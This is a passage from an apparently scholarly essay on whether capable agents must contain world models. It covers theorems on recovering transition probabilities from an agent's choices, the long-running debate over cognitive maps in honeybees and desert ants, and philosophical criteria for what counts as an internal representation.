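These are strange goals, and being good at them is close to already knowing the probabilities, so the premise is stronger than "a variety of simple tasks" suggests. Richens and colleagues think that many other sets of goals would also work, and Cifuentes (2026) found a simpler set in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. Each goal offers a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. Our jumping animal would rather aim for three successful crossings in a row (34 per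 cent likely) than one fall (30 per cent), but would rather aim for one fall than four successful crossings in a row (24 per cent). Those two choices put the probability of a successful crossing between 0.68 and 0.72. The goals still concern a single transition, but they involve far fewer combinations.

### Recovering a model from an unreliable agent

Richens and colleagues tried the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 situations and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering, with ten agents at each length. They then used a simplified version of their algorithm to estimate the transition probabilities from the agents' choices.

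All the agents violated the theorem's assumptions. They failed completely at some goals, no matter how long they were trained or how deep the goals were, so $\delta$ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The algorithm still did well on average.

| Maximum goal depth | Mean error after 500 steps | After 2,000 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
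| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals helped the experienced agents more than the inexperienced ones, and made hardly any difference beyond a depth of 100. At that depth, the algorithm was presumably recovering each agent's own estimates quite precisely, including the mistakes in them.

But Richens and colleagues had built these agents to learn a transition model from experience and use it to choose actions, so the agents did contain estimates that could be read directly. The experiment shows that the algorithm can recover a model from behaviour alone, even when the agent is unreliable. It doesn't test whether an agent built without a transition model would develop one.

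*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) explains why occasional complete failure needn't matter, by replacing the worst failure rate with the average over the test goals. If that average is low and the goals are deep, the average error in the recovered probabilities is also low. Nayebi adds that even perfect probabilities leave some questions open. If the animal jumps from one rock and falls, the probabilities give how often a jump from another rock succeeds, but not whether a jump from that other rock would have succeeded on that occasion.

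Averages can hide that an agent knows one part of its world much better than another. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that if a policy depends only on the present situation and the goal, never randomises and is not optimal, its failure rate will exceed any limit below 1 once the goals are deep enough. They therefore give guarantees for one transition at a time. In a maze of 625 cells, their agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both were at transitions that had passed their test. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it, the agent often went round in circles. The test requires a good estimate of the transition's true probability, so it can check what an agent knows only in an environment that is already known.

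### Immediate goals and a single distant goal

In their second theorem, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent doesn't need a transition model to be optimal for every goal it must achieve at the very next step. It needs to know which action is most likely to achieve each goal, but not how likely that action is to succeed.

The proof uses worlds in which all actions have the same effect. Every policy is then optimal, whatever the transition probabilities are. The policy of an optimal short-sighted agent therefore puts no limit on any individual transition probability, which could be anything from 0 to 1.

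Neither theorem applies to a first-year starling. Its journey takes far too long for the result about immediate goals to apply. The first theorem doesn't apply because the bird has only one destination, or just a heading, and nobody has shown that it could cope with thousands of alternative goals. The same is true of a hatchling whose inherited responses keep it in the gyre.

A policy for a single goal reveals little about the world because it can be perfect while depending only on which option is better. For example, an animal might have two paths across a marsh. In one world, the first path gets it across with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.6. In another world, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.3. The best policy in both worlds is to always take the first path. Natural selection could produce that rule in either world, and nobody could tell from the rule which world it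 came from. A journey with more forks would give us more comparisons, but each would still show only which branch was better.

Other goals would require different behaviour in the two worlds. If the animal had to bet on whether the second path would get it across, it should bet yes in the first world and no in the second. It should do the same if it had to bet on whether four trips in a row along the first path would all succeed, because the chance is 66 per cent in the first world and 41 per cent in the second. Having to meet a range of goals therefore makes the policy reflect the probabilities, whereas getting better at the original crossing wouldn't.

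The starling may still have a transition model, since an animal could have a detailed one and use it for a single purpose. The theorem shows only that we can't infer such a model from the bird's success.

Richens and colleagues suggest that their result may help explain how planning and related abilities evolved. If animals had to solve many either-or navigation problems, and couldn't learn by trial and error because a mistake might kill them, they would need world models whether or not they lived in complex societies. This is possible, but it depends on how many different goals the animals had. The inherited rules of starlings and hatchlings seem to serve very few goals.

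### Agents that randomise or can't see where they are

Cifuentes shows that an agent can avoid learning about the world by choosing at random only if we tolerate a high failure rate. An agent that tosses a coin between two alternatives pursues the better one half the time, so it gets at least half the best possible chance of success. It can therefore achieve a failure rate of 0.5 on every either-or goal without knowing which alternative is better, and its choices reveal nothing. To get below 0.5, it has to favour the better alternative whenever the difference is large, so we can again recover the probabilities, but with a weaker guarantee. For $P=0.5$ and $\delta=0$, the largest errors at depths 51 and 201 are 0.18 and 0.07, compared with 0.10 and 0.05 for agents that don't randomise.

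Cifuentes also proves that the result still holds when the agent can't fully observe its situation, even if every situation looks the same. This seems surprising at first, because it means an agent can have a model of a place without ever knowing where it is.

The result depends on how the goals are defined. A blind version of our jumping animal could wander at random and, because there is no time limit, it would eventually reach the right rock and jump as many times as it needed to. It could achieve the goal without knowing when it had jumped or whether it had got across. It would only need to know which opening bet was better. Cifuentes points out that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false. Defining goals in terms of what the agent observes might also make it false. In a world where everything looks the same, an agent could be optimal at such goals without knowing any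 of the transition probabilities.

Nayebi takes the second route and asks the agent to bet on its own future observations. A turtle might bet on whether the magnetic field would feel stronger after an hour of swimming east. If the right bet would win 75 per cent of the time, an agent that makes the wrong bet one time in ten has a failure rate of about 0.07. An agent with a low average failure rate must therefore bet correctly most of the time, except when the odds are nearly even.

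But this brings back the problem of the two paths, because an agent should make the same bet whether the event has a probability of 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi proves that even perfect answers to every bet of this kind don't generally determine the probabilities. To recover them, we have to let the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery, and vary the lottery's known chance of winning. An agent that assigns the event a probability of 0.6 will choose the lottery over the bet if its chance of winning is 70 per cent, but not if it is 50 per cent. If the agent makes no mistakes, ten lotteries with evenly spaced chances recover the probabilities with a root-mean-square error of at most 0.05.

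Nayebi's separate result about memory applies to the two ants from different nests that met at the same dead beetle. If two histories end in the same observation but call for opposite bets, an agent that remembers them identically must often be wrong after at least one of them. When the right bet would win 75 per cent of the time in each case, the agent's average failure rate is at least one third. Like Wentworth's result, this means that a successful ant needs a state representation, but not that it needs a transition model.

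Nayebi stresses that the tasks determine what a theorem of this kind can prove an agent must represent, and that it can't prove the agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

### Does "recoverable from" mean "contains"?

Richens and colleagues claim only that their theorem shows a world model encoded in the agent's policy. They do not claim that the agent uses this model, for planning or anything else, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. Their titles are bolder, and *General agents need world models*, a conference poster by Richens, Abel and colleagues on the same work, goes as far as "Agents = World models".

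There is some justification for the word "contains". The recovery algorithm is the same for every agent and environment that meets the assumptions, and its only input is the agent's choices. Thobani's mathematician had to know about the waves already to read their height from a rock, but someone running this algorithm may know none of the probabilities, so the information must come from the policy. The result also avoids the weakness of the good regulator theorem, since a constant response would fail many of the bets.

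It is still possible that no part of the agent represents the recovered model. For example, anyone could work out the heating rate from the thermostat's table of starting times in the first section, because the heating starts ten minutes later for each extra degree. The table contains this information, but the device can't extract it. If the owner wanted the room warm by eight instead of seven, the device would have no entry to look up. An engineer could add entries for every time and temperature, and the device could then handle a wide range of goals, but it would still be looking up answers in a table.

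It also matters that the agent succeeds. Lu and colleagues show that if an agent does badly at a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour would succeed. One could construct such a model for the young starlings that Perdeck moved to Switzerland, which behaved as if their winter quarters had moved with them. But a starling that simply keeps its heading doesn't believe that its winter quarters have moved. Richens and colleagues offer a variant of their theorem that recovers an agent's own model, right or wrong, by assuming that the agent acts almost optimally according to that model. This may be useful for studying an agent's mistakes, but it presupposes that the agent has a model.

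A limit on memory would make the step from "recoverable" to "contains" much more plausible. The environment in the experiment has 2,000 combinations of situation, action and next situation. With 100 trials for each and $k$ running from 0 to 100, there are about 200,000 bets. An agent could store every answer separately, but it would need far less memory to store only the value of $k$ at which the answer changes for each combination. That value gives the probability to about the nearest hundredth, so the compressed table would effectively be a transition model.

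The theorem doesn't limit memory, so an agent with enough memory could keep the long list. Both agents would place every bet the same way, so we couldn't tell which one we had by offering more bets. We would need evidence about what is stored inside.

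## Do insects have maps of their surroundings?

Biologists have long hoped to learn what an animal has stored by seeing whether it takes a direct route that it has never travelled between two places it knows. An animal that does this can't be repeating a remembered route. It may be using a cognitive map, which is a stored layout of places that can yield routes between them. This is the only kind of world model discussed in this section.

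The American psychologist Edward Tolman proposed in 1948 that rats form mental maps of their surroundings. He was arguing against psychologists who compared the brain to a telephone switchboard connecting each stimulus to a response. In one of his experiments, rats learned to reach food by a path with several turns. Tolman and his colleagues then blocked the path and opened 18 straight ones that fanned out from the same starting table. About 36 per cent of the rats took the path that pointed almost exactly at the place where the food had been, more than took any other path.

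This is not decisive, because a lamp near the food may have served as a beacon. A rat could also have kept a running sum of its movements, as a desert ant does, and remembered the sum at the food. That would give it the right direction without any knowledge of the room's layout.

### What counts as a map

How strongly a shortcut suggests that an insect has a map depends on how "map" is defined. In 1990, the psychologist C. R. Gallistel defined a cognitive map broadly, as a record in an animal's nervous system of geometric relations in its environment, which the animal uses to plan its movements. The ant's home vector nearly qualifies under this definition. John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel used a stricter definition in their 1978 book on the hippocampus, a brain structure in mammals. They distinguished a map, which relates many places to one another and can serve any goal, from a route, which is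 a series of instructions for reaching one goal.

Most investigators now use the stricter definition of a map. According to *Unpacking the navigation toolbox* (2024), they require at least that several locations share a single coordinate system, so that the animal can compute a path between arbitrary points. The review also describes a possible intermediate, a "vector map" that links several fixed points without putting the whole area into one coordinate system.

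In 1996, the biologist Andrew Bennett argued that a shortcut is evidence of a map in the strict sense only if the experimenter has ruled out three simpler explanations. The route may not be new to the animal. The animal may have got the direction from path integration, or it may have recognised a familiar landmark from an unfamiliar angle and moved towards it. Bennett thought that no experiment on any animal had ruled out all three, and that biologists should stop using the term.

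### Bees released in the wrong place

James Gould applied Tolman's test to insects in 1986. He trained honeybees to visit a feeder, caught them as they left the hive and released them at another site in the area. If the bees knew only the route from the hive, they should have flown in the compass direction they had been about to take. Gould reported that they instead headed for the feeder, which they couldn't see from the release site.

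Fred Dyer got a different result in 1991. He released bees in a quarry, where they couldn't see the landmarks along their usual route, and they flew in the direction that would have been right from the hive. Bees he released on higher ground, with a view of those landmarks, could set the correct course. This fits Bennett's third explanation, because a bee can reach a feeder from a new place if it can see something it normally passes on the way.

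Rüdiger Wehner and Randolf Menzel couldn't reproduce Gould's result either. In 1990 they argued together that neither ants nor bees have cognitive maps (Dhein, 2023, *The cognitive map debate in insects*). Menzel later changed his mind, partly because of an experiment his team published in 2000. One group of bees visited a feeder that stayed in one place. For the other group, the team moved the feeder in a circle around the hive, completing a lap every three hours, so that the bees had no fixed direction home to learn. The team then carried bees from both groups to new sites. Bees from the fixed feeder flew in the direction that would have taken them home from the feeder. Bees from the moving feeder got home much faster than Menzel had expected on their first attempt. He suggested that they were using what they had learned on exploratory flights before the training, though he didn't yet claim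 that this was a map.

Earlier researchers could watch a bee only until it disappeared from sight. Menzel, Greggers and colleagues (2005), in *Honey bees navigate according to a map-like spatial memory*, followed bees for much longer by fixing a small transponder to each one and tracking it with radar. According to *The Waggle Dance as an Intended Flight* (2019), the team caught trained bees as they were about to leave a feeder several hundred metres from the hive, and released them elsewhere in the area they had explored. Each bee first flew the distance and direction that would have taken it home from the feeder. It then searched, changing direction often. Finally, from a place where it could see neither the hive nor the feeder, it flew straight for several hundred metres, either to the hive or to the feeder and then the hive.

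Menzel's team concluded that the bees met two criteria for a map-like memory: they could set a course from any place in their familiar area, and they could choose between at least two goals. Path integration alone can't explain the last flight, because the experimenters had carried the bees to the release site in a dark box. But the bees had flown over this area before, and they could have learned something useful at many places without combining those memories into a map.

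A second series of radar experiments included places that bees had learned about from another bee's dance. Jacobs and Menzel (2014) report in *Navigation outside of the box* that bees flew novel shortcuts between a feeder they knew and a place indicated by a dance, and that how readily they did so depended on the distance and angle between the two. A dance specifies a direction and distance from the hive, so a bee that has watched one has a vector to a place it may never have visited. The bee needs a map to get there from the feeder only if it can't work out the route from vectors alone.

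### Shortcuts without a map

Cruse and Wehner (2011), in *No Need for a Cognitive Map*, built an artificial neural network that navigates by path integration and a set of independent landmark memories. Each memory supplies a vector, an instruction such as "go 100 metres northeast", and a separate motivation network determines which memories are active. The model moves according to a weighted sum of the active vectors, without ever combining the memories into a layout.

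To see how such a system gets home from a new place, suppose a bee has stored a home vector at each of two bushes 200 metres apart. From the western bush, the hive is 100 metres east and 300 metres north. From the eastern bush, it is 100 metres west and 300 metres north. When the bee finds itself lost and recognises both bushes, it averages the two vectors:

$$\tfrac12\big[(100,\,300)+(-100,\,300)\big]=(0,\,300).$$

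If the bee is midway between the bushes, flying 300 metres north takes it home, perhaps along a route it has never flown. It does this without having stored the distance between the bushes or worked out where it is. If it becomes motivated to feed, it can follow vectors to the feeder instead of vectors to the hive, which could explain why some of Menzel's bees went to the feeder first.

An insect can subtract vectors to get from one feeding place to another. *Vector-based navigation in desert ants* (Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this in ants on a Tunisian salt pan in 2005. The ants walked in aluminium channels whose walls hid the landscape but left a strip of sky visible. Feeder A was 4.5 metres from the nest. Feeder B was 5.7 metres from the nest in another channel, 45 degrees to the left for some ants and to the right for others. Each ant made four trips to A,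 four to B and two more to A. The team then removed the food and opened a new channel that extended from A in both directions. B's position was 4.1 metres from A in one of those directions.

Of 60 ants trained on both feeders, 40 made their first turn on the side where B had been. Ants trained only on A showed no preference; eight turned first on the left and nine on the right. Two thirds is a modest majority, and the ants had only two directions to choose from in the channel. Their errors in locating B are better evidence. Seeing only a strip of sky distorts an ant's compass by an amount that depends on the time of day. Voegeli and colleagues calculated that B should have seemed to be anywhere from 2.3 to 5.7 metres from A. The ants concentrated their searches closer to these false positions than to the true one, as expected if they were relying on path integration. A scent or a visible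 mark at B would have drawn them to the true position.

An ant can do this without storing the direction from A to B. Suppose A is straight ahead of the nest and B is to the right. The ant has stored a vector from the nest to each feeder, $\mathbf{R}_A$ and $\mathbf{R}_B$, and its path integration supplies a current vector $\mathbf{C}$ from the nest to where it is now. To reach B, it walks so as to remove the difference between $\mathbf{R}_B$ and $\mathbf{C}$. When it is at A, $\mathbf{C}$ equals $\mathbf{R}_A$, so

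$$\mathbf{R}_B-\mathbf{C}\approx(4.0,\,4.0)-(0,\,4.5)=(4.0,\,-0.5).$$

The ant should go 4 metres to the right and half a metre back towards the nest. According to Voegeli and colleagues, switching from A to B needs no planning either. The longer the ant searches at A without success, the less weight $\mathbf{R}_A$ has, until the ant follows $\mathbf{R}_B$ instead.

The ant might instead subtract one stored vector from the other and ignore its current position according to path integration. Voegeli and colleagues think this less likely because the current vector is so hard to override. In an earlier experiment, researchers carried ants from a feeder directly to their nest entrance, where they could smell the nest and see other ants going in and out. The ants hurried away in the direction that would have been home from the feeder, and their running total returned to zero only once they were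 inside the nest.

This procedure is much more compact than a lookup table, since ten vectors stored at the nest are enough for 90 journeys between feeding places, counting each direction separately. The relation between A and B is recoverable, in the previous section's sense, from the two stored vectors. The ant's steering in effect recovers it, but only when the ant is at one of the two places with an accurate running total. I would therefore hesitate to say that the ant has no stored spatial structure.

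Voegeli and colleagues are reluctant to call it even a vector map, because as far as anyone knows, all the ant's vectors start at the nest.

Remembered views give an insect another way to get home from a new place. An ant or bee stores panoramic views while facing its goal. Later it compares what it sees with those views and moves in the direction that gives the best match. Distant hills and trees look much the same from places a short way apart, so the comparison can guide the insect roughly the right way even from somewhere it has never been. The match gets worse with distance from where the views were stored, and eventually becomes useless.

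In *The internal maps of insects* (2019), Barbara Webb concludes that a few such procedures seem to be enough to explain a wide range of behaviour. In her "base model", the insect doesn't need to work out how places are related, keep its views in any particular order, or even associate views with vectors. She adds that some experimental evidence still doesn't fit and may point to a more integrated map.

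In simulation, an agent using these procedures can learn to get around obstacles efficiently without storing where they are. Lu and Webb (2026), in *An Efficient Insect-Inspired Approach for Visual Point-Goal Navigation*, gave a simulated robot the coordinates of a goal inside a building but no map of the rooms. The robot headed straight for the goal until it hit something. If the obstacle was on its left, it learned to steer right when it next saw a similar view, so its route improved with repetition. It performed about as well as recent artificial agents that need vastly more computation. The study didn't test shortcuts, and the robot always had perfect information about its own position, which no insect has.

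### Shifting the bees' clocks

Experimenters can exploit a weakness in stored home vectors. Bees get their compass directions from the sun and use an internal clock to allow for its movement. If the clock is wrong, every vector that depends on the sun will point the wrong way, but a course set from the arrangement of landmarks shouldn't be affected.

Cheeseman, Millar and colleagues (2014), in *Way-finding in displaced clock-shifted bees proves bees use a cognitive map*, used this to test the averaging of home vectors. The team included Menzel and Gallistel. They caught bees leaving a feeder in a large flat field in Germany, anaesthetised some for six hours to set back their clocks, and kept the others awake in a similar dark container. They then released both groups at another site and tracked them by radar.

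In the first experiment, the team chose a release site where the skyline rose no more than 2 degrees above the horizon, which they argued was too little for a bee to see. The control bees set off at an average heading of 322 degrees and the anaesthetised bees at 24 degrees, about 62 degrees further clockwise. Most of the anaesthetised bees nevertheless got home. If they had still been relying on the sun when they later turned for home, an error of about 62 degrees would have left a bee that started 300 metres from the hive about 310 metres away from it.

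| Experiment and group | Bees that returned | Mean time after the first leg | Mean distance after the first leg |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, clock-shifted | 19 of 24 | 154 s | 1,687 m |
| First, control | 11 of 13 | 140 s | 1,452 m |
| Second, clock-shifted | 10 of 12 | 173 s | 948 m |
| Second, control | 7 of 8 | 95 s | 772 m |

In the second experiment, the bees could see a row of bushes they had flown along in training. Both groups set off in nearly the same direction, at 276 and 271 degrees, so the bushes seem to have overridden the sun compass from the start.

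With so few bees, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Cheeseman and colleagues calculated from the first experiment's return rates that the odds favoured no effect by 3.54 to 1 if the alternative allowed for anything up to a devastating effect, but by only 1.05 to 1 if it allowed for a reduction of at most 20 percentage points. Both groups also flew about a kilometre and a half after the first leg, in a study area roughly 800 metres across, so they must have searched a good deal. Still, bees following vectors that were wrong by 60 degrees should have done much worse, so the result is good evidence against averaged sun-compass vectors as the explanation for these flights.

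The result from Cheeseman's team is much weaker evidence for a map, because the bees might have been matching views. Cheung, Collett and colleagues (2014) made this objection in *Still no convincing evidence for cognitive map use by honeybees*. They questioned the assumption that the landscape contained enough information for a bee to identify where it was, but not enough to guide it home directly. They reconstructed the skyline around the field at a resolution of 4 degrees, coarser than the 2 degrees that Cheeseman's team had assumed, and compared the view from the feeder with the views from two release points. In both cases, the best match pointed close to the direction of the hive. A treeline too low for a bee to see its shape can still darken part of the image, so even a low skyline may help the bee find its way.

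However, their reconstruction used the feeder and hive direction of the second experiment, and the first experiment matters most. The reconstruction shows that view matching was possible at the site, but not that it guided the bees. Cheung and colleagues also suggested that the anaesthetic had erased the bees' home vector rather than shifted their clocks. At least 8 of the 24 anaesthetised bees in the first experiment, and 7 of the 12 in the second, initially flew towards the feeder where they had been trained.

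Cheeseman's team replied that earlier work supported their assumption about the anaesthetic, and that the evidence for view matching came from walking insects. The second point doesn't help them much, because a flying bee sees the ground as well as the skyline and so should have more to match. The word "proves" in their title was premature.

### What would tell the accounts apart

A decisive test has to put an insect somewhere it recognises while making its running total useless. Voegeli and colleagues propose training ants to visit two feeders, each surrounded by distinctive landmarks, then catching an ant as it leaves the nest and carrying it to A. Its current vector is zero because it hasn't walked anywhere. In the example above, an ant that now tries to reach B by the vector procedure will calculate

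$$\mathbf{R}_B-\mathbf{C}=(4.0,\,4.0)-(0,\,0)=(4.0,\,4.0),$$

and end up 4.5 metres beyond B. An ant with a map could recognise A, look up where B is in relation to it, and walk 4 metres to the right. The experimenters would also have to make sure that nothing visible at A matched a view the ant had stored on its way to B, or view matching could produce the same path.

Nobody has done this under well-controlled conditions in ants or bees, according to Voegeli and colleagues. Wehner and a colleague got negative results in preliminary, unpublished experiments with desert ants. Other findings suggest that these ants don't use landmarks to look up their position. When the vector linked to a familiar place conflicts with the ant's running total, the ant follows the running total. In another experiment, researchers repeatedly moved ants a short way from the feeder before letting them walk home.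 Even after dozens of trips, the ants never learned the direct way home from the release point. They adjusted their home vector by some angle, and their outward vector to the feeder shifted by the same angle, as if the two were a single memory used in opposite directions.

Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*, studied bumblebees walking in a laboratory arena and concluded that they store several vectors at once and can recall them at a familiar location to get home. Desert ants seem to lack this recall. Zhang and colleagues disputed the interpretation, and in a 2025 reply Patel and colleagues maintained that parallel vector memories are necessary to explain all the data. Even if they are right, a bee with a map would also have to be able to use the recalled vectors to set a course to somewhere other than home.

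Researchers could also look for the map inside the brain. *Emergent spatial goals in an integrative model of the insect central complex* (2023), which models a region of the insect brain involved in steering, gives a useful criterion. An animal with a map could recover its position from what it sees, and predict what it would see from its position. The paper's model can do neither and still navigates successfully. Nobody has yet found insect cells comparable to those that support the case for maps in mammals, though an insect's map might depend on quite different cells.

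Menzel's current view goes furthest beyond stored vectors on prediction, the second half of that criterion. Menzel (2023), in *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees*, argues that bees expect particular landscape features at the places they fly to, including places they know of only from a dance. He now describes the bee's memory as a network of locations, built from aerial pictures that the bee associates with compass directions. This proposal fits the clock-shift result only if the bee has some way to correct a faulty compass from the landscape. But experiments can test for the expectations it describes, since a bee that expects a feature should behave differently when that feature is missing.

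### Evidence and standards of explanation

Wehner and Menzel disagree less about the facts than the length of their dispute suggests. Both completed doctorates under Martin Lindauer in the same year, and Dhein argues that they also largely agree about what a map is. Wehner says that insects know where to go but not where they are, whereas Menzel thinks that bees know both. Dhein concludes that confusion over definitions never drove the dispute. That seems right about these two, even if Bennett was right that the wider literature used the term in incompatible ways.

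The radar experiments of 2005 are the clearest case in which researchers agreed on the evidence but disagreed about what followed from it. Menzel and his colleagues accepted that Cruse and Wehner's model reproduced the results without a map. Cruse and Wehner thought researchers should prefer the simpler hypothesis. Menzel replied that a model that is simpler on paper may not be simpler for a brain to implement, and that nobody knew enough about the insect brain to say.

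If a model without a map reproduces the data, the data don't show that bees have a map. Dhein reports that Cruse and Wehner claimed to have refuted the map hypothesis, which goes too far, because bees could still have a map. Their model's parameters came from desert ants, and its designers switched memories on and off by hand, so it demonstrated what is possible more than it described a bee.

The exchange over clock-shifted bees is more about evidence. Measurements could show whether the landscape could guide a bee in the first experiment and whether the anaesthetic erased its home vector. Even there, the two sides started from different expectations. Dhein traces Wehner's to a German-speaking tradition of animal behaviour research, including Lorenz, that explained complicated behaviour by specialised instincts and distrusted comparisons with human thought. Menzel drew more on American research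 into learning and worried that scientists expect too little of small brains. Their choice of animals reinforced the difference. A desert ant on a bare salt pan has few landmarks to put on a map, so Menzel can argue that experiments there would fail to detect a map, while Wehner's group can argue that experiments on bees ranging over hundreds of metres leave too much uncontrolled.

The psychologist Nicholas Mackintosh addressed this kind of impasse in a 2002 review titled *Do not ask whether they have a cognitive map, but how they find their way about*. The question of how they find their way already has a fairly detailed answer for the desert ant, which uses a running total, a few stored vectors and a collection of remembered views, weighting each by how reliable it is at the time. For the honeybee, asking how it finds its way replaces one large question with several smaller ones. The most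 important is whether a bee can use the sight of a familiar place to find the way to somewhere other than home.

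## What inside a system makes it a model and not a list of responses?

Even if we can recover a model of the world from a system's behaviour, we can't tell from that whether the system looks up its responses in a list or works them out from an internal state it keeps up to date. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed criteria for telling the two apart, based on what an internal state does, whether the system reuses the state's parts, and how easily an outsider could read the state of the world from it. In this section, "world model" means a state representation that meets one of these criteria. None of them requires a transition model.

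### What a representation has to do

In *Representation Reconsidered*, the philosopher Ramsey (2007) thinks that anyone who calls an internal state a representation should explain what the state does that makes it one. He calls this the job description challenge. It differs from the more familiar problem of what a representation is about. A theory might explain why a state in a frog's brain is about flies rather than small dark dots, but that explanation applies only if the state functions as a representation.

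Ramsey argues that many of the states neuroscientists call representations don't represent anything. He calls them receptors, and people say that a receptor represents something only because that thing reliably causes it. *Representation Re-construed* (Akagi 2018) gives as examples cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges, cells in frogs that respond to flies, and the mechanism that detects prey in a Venus flytrap. When an insect bends a hair on the flytrap's leaf, the leaf closes. Calling the hair a trigger fully describes its role, so by Ramsey's standard it is only a relay. He also rejects "tacit" representation, the idea that a system's wiring as a whole encodes its know-how, because he thinks this confuses what a system represents with what it tends to do. His argument would rule out saying that a hatchling's inherited wiring represents the gyre.

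According to Ramsey, structural representations do meet the challenge. A structural representation is an internal arrangement whose parts are related to one another in the same way as the things they stand for, and the system uses it because of that match. Ramsey illustrates the idea with two cars that steer themselves around an S-shaped track with walls. The first car has rods sticking out of its sides, and when a wall pushes a rod inwards, the steering wheel turns away from that wall. The second car has a rudder that moves along an internal groove as the car advances, and the front wheels point whichever way the rudder points. The second car gets round the bends because its groove has the same shape as the track. Without the walls, it would still drive in an S, while the first car would go straight on.

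The groove is entirely hard-coded, so Ramsey's criterion doesn't exclude inherited models. The programme of the Austrian blackcaps may also meet the criterion, because its two inherited headings come in the same order as the two legs of the route, much as the groove matches the track. A starling's single heading has no parts whose relations could match anything.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, make "uses for that reason" more precise. They think the similarity between a representation and its object has to help cause the system's success, so changing the similarity should change how well the system does. If the groove were recut slightly wrong, the car should scrape the walls, and if it were recut badly, the car should crash. More similarity helps only up to a point, because a very detailed map takes longer to build and use. Their biological example is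 the rat's hippocampus, where the tendency of certain cells to fire together corresponds to the distances between places. If this correspondence helps the rat find food in a maze without landmarks, scrambling it should make the rat get lost.

Some philosophers don't accept that structural representations differ from receptors. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, argues that the two do the same job. For example, the mercury in a thermometer stands higher when the room is warmer, so its possible heights have the same order as the possible temperatures, yet a thermometer seems to be a plain receptor. Facchin, in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, argues that some receptors satisfy even the most demanding account of structural representation. Artiga (2026) finds that the term "structural representation" covers several notions and doubts that any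 of them can do what philosophers want from it.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply that a receptor merely reacts, whereas a structural representation is partly under the system's control, and that only a structural representation influences behavior by resembling what it represents. The point about resemblance seems stronger. A thermostat's switch responds only to whether the temperature has crossed a threshold, so the order of the other temperatures makes no difference to the heating. By this test the distinction is a matter of degree, since a system can use more or less of the order.

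Andy Clark and Rick Grush set a stricter condition in *Towards a Cognitive Robotics* (1999): an internal state should be usable when the thing it stands for is absent. Their main example is an emulator, a circuit that receives a copy of the brain's command to an arm and predicts the signals the arm will send back. It could also run while the arm stays still, which would let someone try out a movement in imagination. But "absent" could mean either that the object is out of reach of the senses while the animal goes on acting, or that the animal uses the state without acting at all. An animal could meet the first, weaker condition and still be unable to plan.

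### One hundred entries or twenty parts

The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a different kind of test in 1981. Wright explains and criticises it in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (1986). Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten descriptive words, such as "bald". Each of its 100 sentences joins one name to one descriptive word. One theory of the language lists the meaning of each sentence separately. Another has 21 rules: one for each name, one for each descriptive word, and one for combining them. Both theories give the same meaning for every sentence, so a speaker who understands all 100 fits either theory.

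Evans thought that only one of the theories might describe what goes on inside the speaker. A speaker who works from reusable parts should have 20 internal states, one for each word. Each state helps to explain the speaker's reactions to ten sentences, and each reaction involves two states. Evans would look for evidence in how people learn and lose the language, and Martin Davies later suggested also looking at how they revise it.

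| What happens | Speaker with 100 separate entries | Speaker with 20 reusable parts |
|---|---|---|
| Hears ten sentences that between them use every word | Understands those ten | Can understand all 100 |
| Loses one internal state | Loses one sentence | Loses ten sentences |
| Finds out that "John" names someone else | Corrects one sentence at a time | Corrects ten sentences at once |

Wright notices that the theory has 21 rules but Evans requires only 20 states. The remaining rule specifies how a name combines with a description, and it doesn't need its own state because the other states do the combining together. Similarly, an ant doesn't need a separate state for the rule for adding up its steps.

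To apply the test to an animal, suppose an ant can be at any of 100 distances from its nest in any of 36 directions. A list of responses would need 3,600 entries, and damage to one entry would leave the ant lost only at that position. If the ant instead keeps updating a single distance and direction, a fault in how it measures direction should affect its journeys home from every position.

Wright agrees that such evidence would be important but doubts that it supports a theory about meaning. Someone could keep the list of 100 sentences and add that a single brain state is involved in every reaction to a sentence about John. This would explain the pattern of damage without claiming that the state means anything. The same objection applies to animals. If one internal state affects all of an ant's journeys home, the ant isn't working from a list, but the state doesn't necessarily stand for the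 way home. We also need to know that the state changes with the ant's position and that the ant goes wrong when the two don't match.

Evans himself thought that having reusable parts is not enough for having beliefs. A rat that avoids a food that once made it sick has only one use for what it has learned. A person who believes that the food is poisonous can keep it away from her family, take small doses to build up a tolerance, or make sure an enemy eats it. Ward (2026) similarly proposes that states that direct behaviour are representations only if they can be separated from particular behaviours. The ant's home vector has more than one use, since the ant follows it to get home and compares it with a stored vector to get to a feeder.

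### Reading the world from the inside

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, wrote their definition for artificial neural networks, but it also works for brains. One of their examples is a robot vacuum cleaner that looks at a living room through a camera. Let $w$ be the real state of the room, $\alpha(w)$ the camera's picture, and $f(\alpha(w))$ the network's internal activity once it has processed the picture. The network contains a world model if

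$$\varphi(w)=g\big(f(\alpha(w))\big)$$

for some simple description $\varphi$ of the world and some simple readout $g$. Here $\varphi$ could be the robot's position on a floor plan, and $g$ could be a weighted sum of the activity of the network's cells. We should then get roughly the same position whether we look at the room or read it from the network. The readout has to be simple because a complicated enough readout could do all the work itself, and we would then find world models everywhere.

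The definition doesn't depend on how well a system performs. A program could predict every position in a game of tic-tac-toe by looking up the moves so far in a table, but Li and colleagues think it would be unhelpful to say such a program has a model of the game. If X takes the top left corner, O takes the centre and X takes the bottom right corner, the board looks the same as if X had taken those corners in the opposite order, but the table has a separate row for each sequence. The program's internal state only records which row it has found. To read the board from the row number, we would need another table about as long as the first, which isn't a simple readout.

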